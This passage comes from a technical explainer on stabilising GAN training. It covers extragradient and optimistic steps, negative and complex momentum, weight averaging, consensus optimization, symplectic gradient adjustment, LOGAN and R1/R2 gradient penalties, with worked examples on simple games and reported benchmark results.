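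Their toy example has a similar weakness. Player 1 minimises (1 + x²)(100 − y²) over x, and player 2 maximises it over y. Near the saddle point at the origin, the curvature is 200 for x and 2 for y, and the updates do not rotate. A shared rate of 0.01 is too large for x, while 0.001 is slow for y. Rates of 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y make both coordinates shrink by 2 per cent per step. Separate rates help here because the two curvatures differ, and they would help for the same reason in ordinary minimisation.

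### Why separate rates do not stop pure rotation

In the game xy, simultaneous steps with rate a for x and b for y are

x ← x − ay,  y ← y + bx

Each step multiplies bx² + ay² by 1 + ab, so the players spiral outwards on an ellipse that grows by a factor of √(1 + ab) per step. Rates of 0.001 and 0.1 give the same growth as a rate of 0.01 for both players. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) proves that the eigenvalues depend only on the product of the two rates in every bilinear game, so making one player faster and the other slower by the same factor does not affect stability.

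The theorem of Heusel and colleagues does not cover xy, because L is linear in y and player 2 has no best response unless x is zero. The Dirac-GAN has the same problem. Mescheder and colleagues tried giving its two players different learning rates, but this did not help. In the Wasserstein version, limiting the discriminator's slope gives it a best response, but that response jumps from one limit to the other as the generator crosses the data. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with a fixed number of discriminator steps at a fixed rate generally fails to converge here too, but they left open whether a true two time-scale schedule would work.

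Separate learning rates can therefore strengthen the effect of curvature that the discriminator already has, but they cannot create curvature. A practical check is to freeze the generator and keep training the discriminator. A faster discriminator may help if its parameters settle, but if they keep growing, its loss needs a restraint first.

### Extragradient steps

Plain simultaneous steps spiral outwards because they use the gradient at the point the players are leaving. An implicit step would use the gradient at the point where the players arrive:

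w_new = w − hξ(w_new)

In the game xy, each step of this update divides the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + h², for any step size h. But w_new appears on both sides of the update rule, so each step requires solving an equation.

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, replaces the unknown arrival point with a guess. The players take a trial step, compute the gradient there, return to the start and use that gradient for the real step:

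w_trial = w − hξ(w)
w_new = w − hξ(w_trial)

When the game xy starts at (1, 0) with h = 0.1, the trial point is (1, 0.1), where ξ is (0.1, −1). The real step from (1, 0) therefore ends at (0.99, 0.1), at distance 0.995 from the origin, while a plain step would end at (1, 0.1), at distance 1.005. Gidel, Berard and colleagues show that each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴. After 100 steps with h = 0.1, the distance is about 0.61, compared with 1.64 for plain simultaneous steps. The distance shrinks fastest in this game, by 13 per cent per step, when h is about 0.71, and the method diverges when h is above 1.

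The reason shows up in the eigenvalues. For each eigenvalue λ of the game Hessian, an extragradient step multiplies the matching part of the distance by

1 − hλ + h²λ²

An imaginary λ produces rotation without attraction, but λ² is then a negative real number, so the last term pulls the players inwards.

The gain can be just as large when there is some attraction towards the equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues used a game with eigenvalues 1 ± 10i to show slow convergence. In this game, plain gradient descent takes about 139 steps to halve the distance to the equilibrium, even at the best step size. Extragradient with h = 0.07 takes between two and three steps. Each of these steps needs two gradient evaluations, but the total is still less than a twentieth of the number plain gradient descent needs.

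The guarantees are weaker for large networks. The proofs cover monotone games, in which the symmetric part of the game Hessian never has a negative eigenvalue, and a slightly wider class of coherent games. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that the last iterate of the extragradient method converges in coherent games. GANs made of neural networks are generally not monotone. With small batches and a fixed step size, the bounds from Gidel, Berard and colleagues apply to an average over training and leave an error proportional to the step size and the variance of the gradients.

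### Optimistic steps

An extragradient step discards the gradient from its trial step. Optimistic training avoids this waste by reusing the previous trial gradient to make the next trial step. Let u_t be the trial point at step t. Then

u_t = w_t − hξ(u_{t−1})
w_{t+1} = w_t − hξ(u_t)

The next trial point is w_{t+1} − hξ(u_t), which equals w_t − 2hξ(u_t). Substituting w_t = u_t + hξ(u_{t−1}) leaves a rule in the trial points alone:

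u_{t+1} = u_t − 2hξ(u_t) + hξ(u_{t−1})

This rule computes one new gradient per step and stores the previous one. It is equivalent to a plain step with the gradient ξ(u_t) + [ξ(u_t) − ξ(u_{t−1})], which is what the next gradient would be if it changed by the same amount again. On xy with h = 0.1, the distance is multiplied by 0.60 every 100 steps in the long run. This is about as fast as the extragradient method, with half as many gradient computations, but the step size must stay below about 0.58 instead of 1.

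Daskalakis and colleagues proposed this rule for GANs and proved that in bilinear games the last iterate ends up within a distance of the equilibrium that shrinks as the step size does. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened the result by showing that, with a suitable fixed step size, the remaining distance shrinks exponentially, which agrees with the calculation for xy.

Daskalakis and colleagues first tested the rule on short DNA sequences whose true distribution they knew. They drew 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides and trained 50 Wasserstein GANs for each optimiser and learning rate. When they chose the checkpoint with the lowest discriminator loss on held-out data, optimistic training came closer to the true distribution than variants of ordinary gradient descent. At the last epoch, Optimistic Adam gave the best results. Adam is a common optimiser that averages recent gradients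 and scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. The optimistic version applies the same correction to Adam's steps.

On CIFAR-10, Optimistic Adam also reached higher inception scores than ordinary Adam. In both experiments it did best with one discriminator step per generator step. Daskalakis and colleagues had expected this, because the method predicts the next gradient from the last two, and taking five discriminator steps between generator steps makes that prediction less accurate.

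Gidel, Berard and colleagues compared more variants on CIFAR-10, running each five times for 500,000 generator updates. On a WGAN-GP, ordinary Adam with simultaneous steps reached an inception score of 7.51. Extragradient Adam reached 7.90, Optimistic Adam 7.98, and their own version with reused gradients 7.84. On an older Wasserstein GAN, which limits the discriminator by clipping its weights to a fixed range, only extragradient Adam beat simultaneous Adam, by 6.38 to 6.05. Optimistic Adam scored 5.74. The second gradient may therefore be worth computing when predicting from past gradients fails. They also found the look-ahead methods less sensitive to the learning rate, which reduces the number of tuning runs needed. However, comparing methods at equal numbers of generator updates favours extragradient, because each of its updates requires two gradient computations.

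### Negative and complex momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

w_{t+1} = w_t − hξ(w_t) + β(w_t − w_{t−1})

In ordinary minimisation, a positive momentum coefficient β, often 0.9, speeds up progress along long valleys. In a game where the updates rotate around the equilibrium, the previous step points partly outwards, so repeating part of it makes the updates spiral outwards faster. A negative β subtracts part of the previous step, which damps the rotation.

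Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues found that this friction is strong enough only with alternating steps. Bilinear games diverged with simultaneous steps for every real β they tried, but alternating steps converge when β is −½ for one player and 0 for the other. Convergence is slow, though. On xy with h = 0.1, the distance shrinks by only 11% per 100 steps in the long run.

Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues then trained image GANs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes. They kept the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied the discriminator's. Negative values generally gave better samples. These GANs used the original generator loss instead of the usual non-saturating one, and each setting had only one run. They also note that successful GANs had been using less and less momentum over the years, with some using none. This trend is consistent with their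 theory but could have other causes.

*Complex Momentum for Optimization in Games* makes β a complex number, with size |β| and angle φ. The optimiser keeps a complex running sum of gradients and moves the parameters by its real part, so a gradient from k steps ago has weight |β|^k cos(kφ). With φ = π/8, recent gradients have positive weights, those from five to eleven steps ago have negative weights, and older ones continue to alternate in sign. Because gradients in a rotating game reverse over time, a suitable angle can cancel part of the rotation.

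Momentum with a complex β works on bilinear games even with simultaneous steps, where no real β does. A small angle in β keeps much of the speed of ordinary momentum in directions without rotation, which are common in trained GANs. Each step needs almost the same computation as ordinary momentum, but the running sum takes twice the memory.

The largest test used BigGAN, a large image GAN, on CIFAR-10. Changing only the discriminator's momentum from 0 to a complex number of magnitude 0.8 raised the best inception score in ten runs from 9.10 to 9.25, and the worst from 8.90 to 8.96. With a real momentum of 0.8, the worst run scored 3.12. Making the momentum complex therefore prevented failures that a large real momentum caused, but the gain over no momentum was small.

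### Averaging the weights

A different remedy lets the players circle and uses the centre of their orbit. In the game xy with alternating steps, player 1's update can be written as hy_t = x_t − x_{t+1}. Adding this up over T steps cancels everything except the ends:

average of y = (x_0 − x_T) / (hT)

Since x stays bounded, the average of y falls towards zero as 1/T. The same argument applies to the average of x. Starting from (1, 0) with h = 0.1, both averages are within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps, but the last iterate is still about as far from the equilibrium as at the start.

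This requires the orbit to stay bounded. With simultaneous steps, x_T grows exponentially, so dividing by T doesn't keep the average small. After 1,000 steps the players are at distance 145 from the equilibrium and their average is at about 1.45, which is still further away than they were at the start.

When player 1's loss is convex and player 2's gain is concave, a similar guarantee holds for the average of the players' parameters over training, if the steps are suitably small and the parameters stay within a bounded region. Neural networks do not meet the convex-concave condition, because the average of two good sets of weights need not be good. For this reason, Daskalakis and colleagues ruled out averaging for GANs, and *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* says averaging has no tangible benefit beyond monotone games.

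Experiments were more favourable. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, averaged the generator's weights outside the training loop, so that the average never influenced either player. They compared a uniform average with an exponential moving average (EMA), which gradually forgets old weights:

θ_EMA ← βθ_EMA + (1 − β)θ

On xy, an EMA of the players' parameters circles the equilibrium without converging, but its circle is smaller than theirs. How much smaller depends on how its memory, roughly 1/(1 − β) steps, compares with the length of a turn. At h = 0.1 a turn takes about 63 steps. With β = 0.999 the memory covers about 16 turns, and the EMA's circle is about 1 per cent the size of the players'. With β = 0.9 the memory covers only ten steps, and the figure is about 73 per cent. Yazıcı and colleagues also proved that near an equilibrium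 the EMA converges if and only if the underlying training does, so averaging cannot make a diverging run converge.

Yazıcı and colleagues found that both kinds of averaging improved inception scores and FID across several datasets, architectures and losses. The EMA was more reliable. The uniform average included poor weights from early in training, so they had to start it late. On a grid of 16 Gaussian clusters, plain training with an EMA beat Optimistic Adam, consensus optimization and a gradient penalty when none of the three used averaging. Adding an EMA improved each of those methods. Yazıcı and colleagues conclude that the other methods still cycle. That is possible, but averaging also removes noise from small batches, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

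Gidel, Berard and colleagues found that averaging and look-ahead add up. The table gives the inception scores of their WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10.

| Optimiser | No average | Uniform average | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous steps | 7.51 | 7.68 | 7.60 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps per generator step | 7.57 | 8.01 | 7.66 |
| Extragradient Adam | 7.90 | 8.47 | 8.13 |
| Adam with reused gradients | 7.84 | 8.01 | 7.99 |
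| Optimistic Adam | 7.98 | 8.18 | 8.10 |

The uniform average did better than the EMA in every row here, so the EMA is not always the better choice. It still became the usual one, largely because it needs only one extra copy of the generator and a single run can track several values of β at once. Karras and colleagues had already used an EMA in 2017 to train GANs that produced large, realistic faces, and later image GANs such as BigGAN and StyleGAN also draw their samples from an averaged generator.

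### Which change to try first

Alternating steps, with one discriminator step per generator step and an EMA of the generator, are a sensible starting point because they add almost no computation. Separate learning rates are the next thing to try, provided that the discriminator converges when the generator is frozen. If the players still circle, Optimistic Adam is the look-ahead method that adds the least computation, and it works best without extra discriminator steps. The extragradient method requires a second gradient, but the extra computation is justified if optimistic steps are unstable or the learning rate is hard to tune. Complex momentum suits code that has to update both players at once.

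In the table, a factor below 1 means that the players approach the equilibrium of xy. All rows use h = 0.1.

| Method | Gradients per player and step | Extra memory | Long-run change in distance on xy per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1 | None | × 1.64 |
| Simultaneous steps, rates a and b | 1 | None | × (1 + ab)^50 |
| Alternating steps | 1, one player after the other | None | None: closed orbit |
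| Five discriminator steps per generator step | 1 for the generator, 5 for the discriminator | None | None: closed orbit |
| Alternating steps with negative momentum | 1, one player after the other | Previous step | × 0.89 |
| Complex momentum | 1 | Two running sums | Shrinks with a suitable β |
| Optimistic steps | 1 | Previous gradient | × 0.60 |
| Extragradient steps | 2 | Copy of the weights | × 0.61 |
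| EMA with alternating steps, β = 0.999 | 1, one player after the other | Copy of the averaged weights | None: orbit about 1 per cent as wide |

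## Correcting the rotation with second derivatives

Look-ahead methods estimate how the gradient is about to change by computing or storing an extra gradient. Second-derivative corrections calculate this change from the game Hessian H. They can be much faster where the players rotate strongly. In the game xy with step size 0.1, they reduce the distance to equilibrium from 1 to about 0.00005 in 100 steps, while the extragradient method reduces it to 0.61. But second-derivative corrections need more computation per step and can draw the players to a point that training should avoid.

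### Consensus optimization

Descent on ½‖ξ‖², whose gradient is Hᵀξ, leads straight to the equilibrium of xy. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder and colleagues found that minimising this function alone worked badly in practice. It can lead to an unstable fixed point, or to a local minimum where ξ is not zero. They therefore added its gradient to the ordinary one:

w ← w − h(ξ + λHᵀξ)

This is the same as adding λ · ½‖ξ‖² to both players' losses. The method is called consensus optimization because the shared term encourages the players to agree.

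In the game xy, Hᵀξ is simply (x, y), so the update is

x ← x − h(y + λx),  y ← y + h(x − λy)

The new terms pull each player's parameter towards zero. From (1, 0) with h = 0.1 and λ = 1, the first step ends at (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.906 from the origin. Each step multiplies the distance by √0.82, so after 100 steps it is 0.00005.

The correction works by turning rotation into attraction. If the symmetric part S and the antisymmetric part A of the game Hessian commute, meaning that SA = AS, an eigenvalue a + ib becomes

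a + λ(a² + b²) + ib

The correction adds more attraction when the rotation b is stronger. For xy, the eigenvalues ±i become 1 ± i. Mescheder and colleagues proved that in zero-sum games, with small enough steps, the method converges near a local Nash equilibrium where H is invertible. They also showed that a large enough λ makes the imaginary parts as small as desired relative to the real parts. But a larger λ makes the eigenvalues larger, which again limits the step size.

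### Symplectic gradient adjustment

The term Hᵀξ is the sum of Sξ and Aᵀξ, and only Aᵀξ comes from the rotation. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed keeping that part alone:

w ← w − h(ξ + λAᵀξ)

This method is called symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), after the geometry that underlies Hamiltonian mechanics. In the game xy, S is zero, so SGA and consensus optimization take the same steps.

In a two-player zero-sum game, SGA amounts to adding λ/2 times the squared size of the opponent's gradient to each player's loss. In the game xy, player 2's gradient has size |x|, so player 1's loss gains ½λx², which gives it the curvature it lacked. Consensus optimization also penalizes the size of each player's own gradient, and this extra penalty can do harm.

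The harm is clearest in ordinary minimisation, where A is zero and SGA changes nothing. Consensus optimization turns a curvature of s into s + λs². With λ = 1, curvatures of 1 and 100 become 2 and 10,100, so their ratio rises from 100 to 5,050. Gradient descent then needs about 50 times as many steps, because the largest curvature limits the step size and progress is slowest in the direction with the smallest curvature.

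*Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics* (Nie and Patel, 2018) gives a small example of a GAN that has both this problem and strong rotation. The real data follow a Gaussian with variance σ² in each direction, the generator shifts Gaussian noise of the same variance, and the discriminator is linear. If σ² is 0.01 and the generator's correct shift has length 10, one pair of eigenvalues has imaginary parts 200 times as large as its real parts. In another pair, one eigenvalue is about 10,000 times the other. Nie and Patel proved that consensus optimization cannot ease both problems in this GAN. They proposed penalizing each player only for its opponent's gradient, which in a zero-sum game is SGA with a fixed positive λ.

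The strength λ needs tuning together with the step size. The game with weak attraction and strong rotation, whose eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i, shows why. SGA changes them to

1 + 100λ ± 10(1 − λ)i

With λ = 0.1 the eigenvalues are 11 ± 9i, and the largest safe step rises from 0.0198 to about 0.109. The runs of Balduzzi and colleagues follow this pattern. SGA converged faster than gradient descent at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.032, and began to overshoot only at 0.1. With λ = 1 the rotation disappears, but both eigenvalues are 101 and the largest safe step falls back to 0.0198.

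### Computing the correction and choosing its sign

For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries. SGA never needs the whole matrix, only the products Hᵀξ and Hξ, the second of which is the rate at which ξ changes as the parameters move along ξ. Automatic differentiation computes each product for roughly the cost of another gradient. The algorithm of Balduzzi and colleagues has four steps:

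1. Compute ξ, each player's gradient of its own loss.
2. Compute Hξ and Hᵀξ, and from them Aᵀξ = ½(Hᵀξ − Hξ).
3. Set λ to +1 or −1, whichever is the sign of (1/d)(ξ · Hᵀξ)(Aᵀξ · Hᵀξ) + 0.1, where d is the number of parameters.
4. Pass ξ + λAᵀξ to any optimiser in place of the gradient.

The product ξ · Hᵀξ equals ξᵀSξ, whose sign indicates whether a nearby fixed point is stable. The product Aᵀξ · Hᵀξ is positive if a small step along −Aᵀξ would reduce ‖ξ‖, and so lead towards the fixed point. Together they give λ the sign that bends the path towards stable points and away from unstable ones. In a game of pure rotation such as xy, ξ · Hᵀξ is zero, so the added 0.1 makes λ positive.

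Balduzzi and colleagues derived the method from five requirements. The table compares the methods against them.

| Requirement | Plain gradient | Consensus optimization | SGA with λ > 0 | SGA with the sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corrected direction keeps the whole of ξ's component along itself, up to a positive factor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the players share one function, training descends it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
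| If the game is pure rotation, training descends ½‖ξ‖² | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, thanks to the added 0.1 |
| Near a stable point, the correction does not turn the path away from it | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes, unless the 0.1 decides the sign |
| Near an unstable point, the correction does not turn the path towards it | Yes | No | Not always | Yes, unless the 0.1 decides the sign |

Letcher and colleagues later proved that SGA without a sign test converges to a stable fixed point when it starts nearby, if the steps are small and 0 < λ < 4/(σ_max − σ_min), where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S. They also proved that if SGA starts at a random point near a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with negative real part, it almost never converges to that fixed point when λ and the steps are small.

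Their convergence theorem requires S to have no negative eigenvalues. Berard and colleagues found negative curvature in their trained generators, which gives S a negative eigenvalue, so the theorem does not cover the points where those GANs did well.

### How a correction can lead to the wrong point

The size of the gradient is zero at a maximum as well as at a minimum, so reducing it can lead to either. Balduzzi and colleagues demonstrate this with two players who both minimise

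−(c/2)(x² + y²)

where c is positive. The origin is the worst point for both players, and ordinary gradient steps move away from it. The gradient ξ is −c(x, y), and Hᵀξ is c²(x, y). Consensus optimization therefore follows

ξ + λHᵀξ = c(λc − 1)(x, y)

If λ is greater than 1/c, this vector points away from the origin, so training moves in the opposite direction, towards the maximum. With c = 10 and h = 0.01, each ordinary step increases the distance from the origin by 10 per cent, but with λ = 1 each step reduces it by 90 per cent. SGA avoids this failure because there is no rotation to correct here.

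SGA fails when rotation is strong and the players should drift slowly outwards. In a second example from Balduzzi and colleagues, the losses are

ℓ₁ = −(ε/2)x² − xy,  ℓ₂ = −(ε/2)y² + xy

with a small positive ε. Both players have negative curvature at the origin, so it is neither stable nor a local Nash equilibrium. The corrected gradient is

(λ − ε)(x, y) + (1 + ελ)(−y, x)

The first term pulls the players toward the origin whenever λ exceeds ε, which almost any useful λ does, and the second only rotates them around it. With ε = 0.05 and h = 0.1, each ordinary step increases their distance from the origin by about 1 per cent, while each SGA step with λ = 1 reduces it by about 9 per cent.

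The sign test is supposed to prevent this. Here ξ · Hᵀξ is −ε‖ξ‖² and Aᵀξ · Hᵀξ is ‖ξ‖², so their product is negative and λ should be −1. However, the product shrinks with the fourth power of the gradient's norm, while the added 0.1 stays fixed. With ε = 0.05, the 0.1 outweighs the product when ‖ξ‖ is below √2, about 1.41. Players who start there get λ = +1 and converge to the unstable point. The constant therefore has to suit the scale of the gradients, and 0.1 is not safe for every game.

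Balduzzi and colleagues use a similar test in their aligned version of consensus optimization, which adds λHᵀξ if ξ · Hᵀξ is positive and subtracts it if the product is negative. This prevents convergence to the maximum in their first example, but it still widens the spread of curvatures in ordinary minimisation.

### Tests on small games and GANs

Balduzzi and colleagues compared SGA with optimistic steps on a zero-sum game with the loss w₁ᵀw₂. They fixed λ at 1, tried learning rates from 0.01 to 1.75 and stopped each run after 250 steps. A run counted as converged if the average absolute loss over its last ten steps was below 0.01. Optimistic steps were faster at their best learning rates, but they converged only at rates between 0.3 and 1.2, while SGA converged over a wider range.

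The upper figure exceeds the optimistic rule's limit of about 0.58, so the learning rates may use different scales. SGA's advantage at low rates does agree with the calculation for xy. With h = 0.01, SGA reduces the distance by a factor of 12 in 250 steps, while optimistic steps reduce it by only about 1 per cent. The optimistic correction shrinks with the step size, whereas the strength of SGA's correction is set separately by λ.

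They also tested two games with four players in which every pair had opposed interests. SGA again converged faster than optimistic steps and over a wider range of learning rates, with optimistic steps diverging at rates above 0.22. Neither comparison accounts for the extra computation that SGA needs per step.

Mescheder and colleagues tested consensus optimization for GANs on the ring of eight narrow Gaussian clusters, where ordinary training had jumped from cluster to cluster. They trained the same networks with λ = 10, the RMSProp optimiser and a learning rate of 0.0001, and within 20,000 steps the samples settled smoothly on all eight clusters. As the theory predicts, the correction moved the eigenvalues away from the imaginary axis, clearly to the side where training converges.

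They then trained convolutional GANs on photographs from CIFAR-10 and faces from CelebA. They removed batch normalisation, which usually stabilises these networks, and for CelebA they also added residual layers and gave every layer the same number of filters. Ordinary training often fails on such designs, but consensus optimization produced usable images on both datasets. Its inception score on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than that of alternating updates, and the gap widened when the networks had four convolutional layers instead of three.

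SGA reached the correct distribution within 8,000 steps on the grid of 16 clusters, where ordinary training first collapsed and then hopped between modes. Both networks had six layers of 384 units, and Balduzzi and colleagues chose the learning rates by looking at the samples at the end of each run. The sign test sped up convergence only slightly, and consensus optimization did about as well as SGA, so the failure cases, though real, did not affect this GAN.

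Letcher and colleagues also tested GANs on data without separate modes, drawn from a 75-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. A GAN trained with RMSProp captured the variance in about one direction and almost none in the other 74. With SGA, the 75 variances of the generated data lay between 0.6 and 1.5. A GAN can thus lose variety even when the data have only one mode, and in this case SGA restored most of it.

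Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Adaptive Composite Gradient*, repeated the cluster tests with 5 and 16 Gaussians. After 10,000 steps, consensus optimization and SGA had converged, but RMSProp had not, whether its updates were simultaneous or alternating. However, they ran RMSProp at a learning rate of 0.0005 and the two corrections at 0.0001, so part of the difference may come from the smaller steps, which can prevent overshoot on their own. Both corrections took longer to run than RMSProp.

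### LOGAN, an approximation at ImageNet scale

*LOGAN* (Wu, Donahue and colleagues, 2019), the largest test of these ideas, used an indirect version of SGA. Before each update, it moved the generator's random input z a short way along the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to z, so that the generated image scored higher. Both networks then trained on this improved image, and the gradients also ran back through the change in z.

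Backpropagating through that change produces second-derivative terms similar to those in SGA. Full SGA needs second derivatives that mix the two networks' parameters, while LOGAN needs only those that mix z with each network's parameters separately. In the largest experiment, z had just 256 numbers.

The plain version moves z by αg. A better version, based on natural gradient descent, moves it by

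αg / (β + ‖g‖²)

which prevents very large moves where the gradient is large. The table gives the results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 128 × 128 pixels, and on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet baseline is BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN.

| Images and model | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, BigGAN-deep baseline | 4.92 | 126.6 |
| ImageNet, LOGAN with plain steps in z | 4.86 | 127.7 |
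| ImageNet, LOGAN with natural-gradient steps | 3.36 | 148.2 |
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 29.3 | 7.42 |
| CIFAR-10, plain steps in z | 23.1 | 7.80 |
| CIFAR-10, LOGAN with natural-gradient steps | 17.7 | 8.67 |

The ImageNet figures for the baseline and LOGAN are averages over five runs, and the gain from natural-gradient steps is far larger than the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues did not adjust z when generating ImageNet samples for evaluation, so the improvement must come from training. On CIFAR-10 they took ten steps in z during evaluation, which may account for part of the gain there.

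The experiment supports LOGAN as a method, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from LOGAN's resemblance to SGA. When Wu and colleagues blocked the second-derivative terms for the generator, the discriminator or both, training diverged early each time, so the terms are necessary once training adjusts z. But the plain version also contains these terms, and it barely improved on the baseline on ImageNet. It needed a step size of only 0.0001 to remain stable, so its terms may have been too small to matter.

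LOGAN also did not make training permanently stable. BigGAN-deep collapsed after about 300,000 steps and LOGAN after about 600,000. Each LOGAN step took about three times as long as a BigGAN-deep step.

### What the corrections cost

Consensus optimization requires double backpropagation. One backward pass computes ξ, and a second differentiates ‖ξ‖² through every operation of the first, so the software has to keep those operations in memory. SGA also needs the product Hξ, although in a zero-sum game the opponent's squared gradient gives the same correction without it. Qi and colleagues overstate the computation required when they say that SGA has to compute the full Hessian, but even the efficient version makes each step noticeably slower.

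Estimating ‖ξ‖² from mini-batches biases it upward. Suppose the true gradient of one parameter is zero, but half the training examples give a gradient of +1 and half give −1. The square of the true gradient is zero, but the squared gradient is always 1 for a single example and averages 1/64 for independent batches of 64. A penalty on the measured ‖ξ‖² therefore also penalises noise and pushes the players towards parameters where the examples' gradients agree. Mescheder and colleagues note that this bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, and that subtracting a multiple of the gradients' sample variance removes it. Computing H and ξ from separate batches also removes it.

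A strong correction can also create spurious attractors, as in the example where both players end at their worst point. Mescheder and colleagues warn that a high λ can make unstable points stable and lead to poor solutions. They also found their method less stable in deeper networks. They attribute this to gradients that can differ greatly in size between layers, so that a single penalty on all of them can be too strong for some layers and too weak for others.

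Finally, the correction can make a player increase its own loss. At x = −1 and y = 0.1 in the game xy, player 1's own gradient is 0.1, so it should lower x. With λ = 1, the corrected gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so player 1 raises x instead. With h = 0.1 and y held fixed, its loss rises from −0.1 to −0.091. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they want a stable point with good samples, and the players' losses are only a means to it. The increase matters more if each player's loss measures something the designer wants.

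### Why large GANs relied on other remedies

The best-documented reason is the computation required. Wu and colleagues, including Balduzzi, wrote that SGA takes a lot of compute to scale and left open whether Hessian-vector products could make it practical for very large models. They used an approximation for their own large GAN, and even that tripled the time per step.

The alternatives also worked well. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the progress in image GANs to better architectures and to regularising particular parts of the networks. Averaging the generator's weights added almost no overhead, and in the tests of Yazıcı and colleagues it improved ordinary training more than consensus optimization did. Balduzzi and colleagues and Letcher and colleagues published tests of full SGA only on small games and synthetic data, so builders of large image GANs had little reason to accept its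 overhead.

The corrections are most useful for a small GAN whose training rotates strongly and doesn't settle with look-ahead methods. If the game is zero-sum, the simplest version to try is adding the opponent's squared gradient to each player's loss. The risk of creating a false attractor is lower if λ starts small and is raised until the oscillations shrink. Letcher and colleagues point out that second derivatives are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning, which also makes the corrections harder to use for players that train by policy gradient.

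## Restraining the discriminator

Consensus optimization and SGA change the gradients of both players, but adding curvature for only one player can be enough to stabilise training. In the Dirac-GAN, the two-parameter GAN whose parameters circle the equilibrium, nothing pulls the discriminator's slope toward zero. Adding a loss term that penalises the slope creates this pull. Many of the best-known image GANs use such a term.

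### Damping the game xy

Suppose player 2's loss in the game xy becomes −xy + (γ/2)y², while player 1's loss stays the same. Simultaneous steps are then

x ← x − hy,  y ← y + h(x − γy)

The new term has no gradient at y = 0, so the equilibrium stays at the origin. The game Hessian now has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, γ), and its eigenvalues are

γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1)

Any positive γ gives the eigenvalues a positive real part. For γ below 2, in the long run each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − hγ + h². With γ = 1 and h = 0.1 this is 0.91, so each step multiplies the distance by √0.91, or about 0.954. After 100 steps, less than 1 per cent of the distance remains.

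Player 1 has no penalty, but x still goes to zero because the rotation turns errors in x into errors in y. SGA converges faster because it also penalises player 1 in this game.

The table shows the effect of the penalty's strength at h = 0.1.

| γ | Eigenvalues | Long-run change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±i | +0.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.025 ± 1.00i | +0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 ± 0.97i | −2.0% |
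| 1 | 0.5 ± 0.87i | −4.6% |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | −10% |
| 10 | 0.10 and 9.90 | −1.0% |
| 25 | 0.04 and 24.96 | Diverges |

If γ is smaller than h, the overshoot from each step outweighs the damping. At γ = 2 the rotation disappears. With a much larger γ, player 2 settles almost immediately at its best response, y = x/γ, which is so close to zero that player 1 hardly moves. Above about γ = 20, the step size is too large for player 2's curvature and y overshoots further with each step.

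### The R1 and R2 penalties

The slope of a neural discriminator differs from one input to another, so a penalty has to specify where to measure it. Let D(x) be the raw score of a picture x, and ∇ₓD(x) its gradient with respect to the pixels. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two gradient penalties:

R1 = (γ/2) E[‖∇ₓD(x)‖²] over real data

R2 = (γ/2) E[‖∇ₓD(x)‖²] over generated samples

Both penalties simplify a weighted penalty that Roth and colleagues derived in 2017. In the Dirac-GAN, the score ψx has slope ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal (γ/2)ψ². The rotation in the Dirac-GAN is half as strong as in the game xy and disappears at γ = 1.

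Computing the penalty exactly requires double backpropagation, first to the pixels and then to the discriminator's weights. But small batches don't bias it, unlike the penalty in consensus optimization, because it averages squared slopes instead of squaring the average slope.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges locally under three assumptions:

- The equilibrium generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the equilibrium discriminator scores zero on the real data and in a small region around them.
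- The function that the GAN loss applies to the scores has a nonzero slope and negative curvature at a score of zero, as in the original GAN.
- Near the equilibrium, the parameter settings that are equivalent to it form a smooth surface for each network. Any move off the discriminator's surface has a second-order effect on its squared score or squared slope at the real data. Any move off the generator's surface changes its samples in a way that the discriminator can detect.

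Simultaneous and alternating steps then both approach the set of equilibria at an exponential rate, provided that training starts close enough to it and the learning rates are small enough. Unlike Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, this one does not require generated samples to lie in the same region as the real data, a condition the Dirac-GAN violates. In the proof, the penalty adds a term to Q, the discriminator's own curvature. This term is γ times the squared sensitivity of the discriminator's slope to its parameters. In the Dirac-GAN, Q is zero and the slope is the parameter ψ itself, so the sensitivity is 1 and the sum is γ.

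The theorem covers only the end of a successful run, because random initial weights are not close to an equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues therefore tested R1 on images too. One GAN learned to generate all 1,000 ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels, and another learned to generate faces at 1024 × 1024. Training on these problems remained stable with R1 but soon ended in mode collapse without a penalty. They used γ = 10 for several image datasets.

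### Wasserstein GANs, WGAN-GP and instance noise

Earlier attempts to restrain the discriminator had a different aim, which was to train the generator on a distance that shrinks as its samples approach the real data. If real data lie at 0 and all generated samples at θ, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it doesn't fall as the generator gets closer. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution's mass must move to match the other, is |θ| and falls steadily. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) estimates this distance with a discriminator whose slope may not exceed a fixed limit, usually 1.

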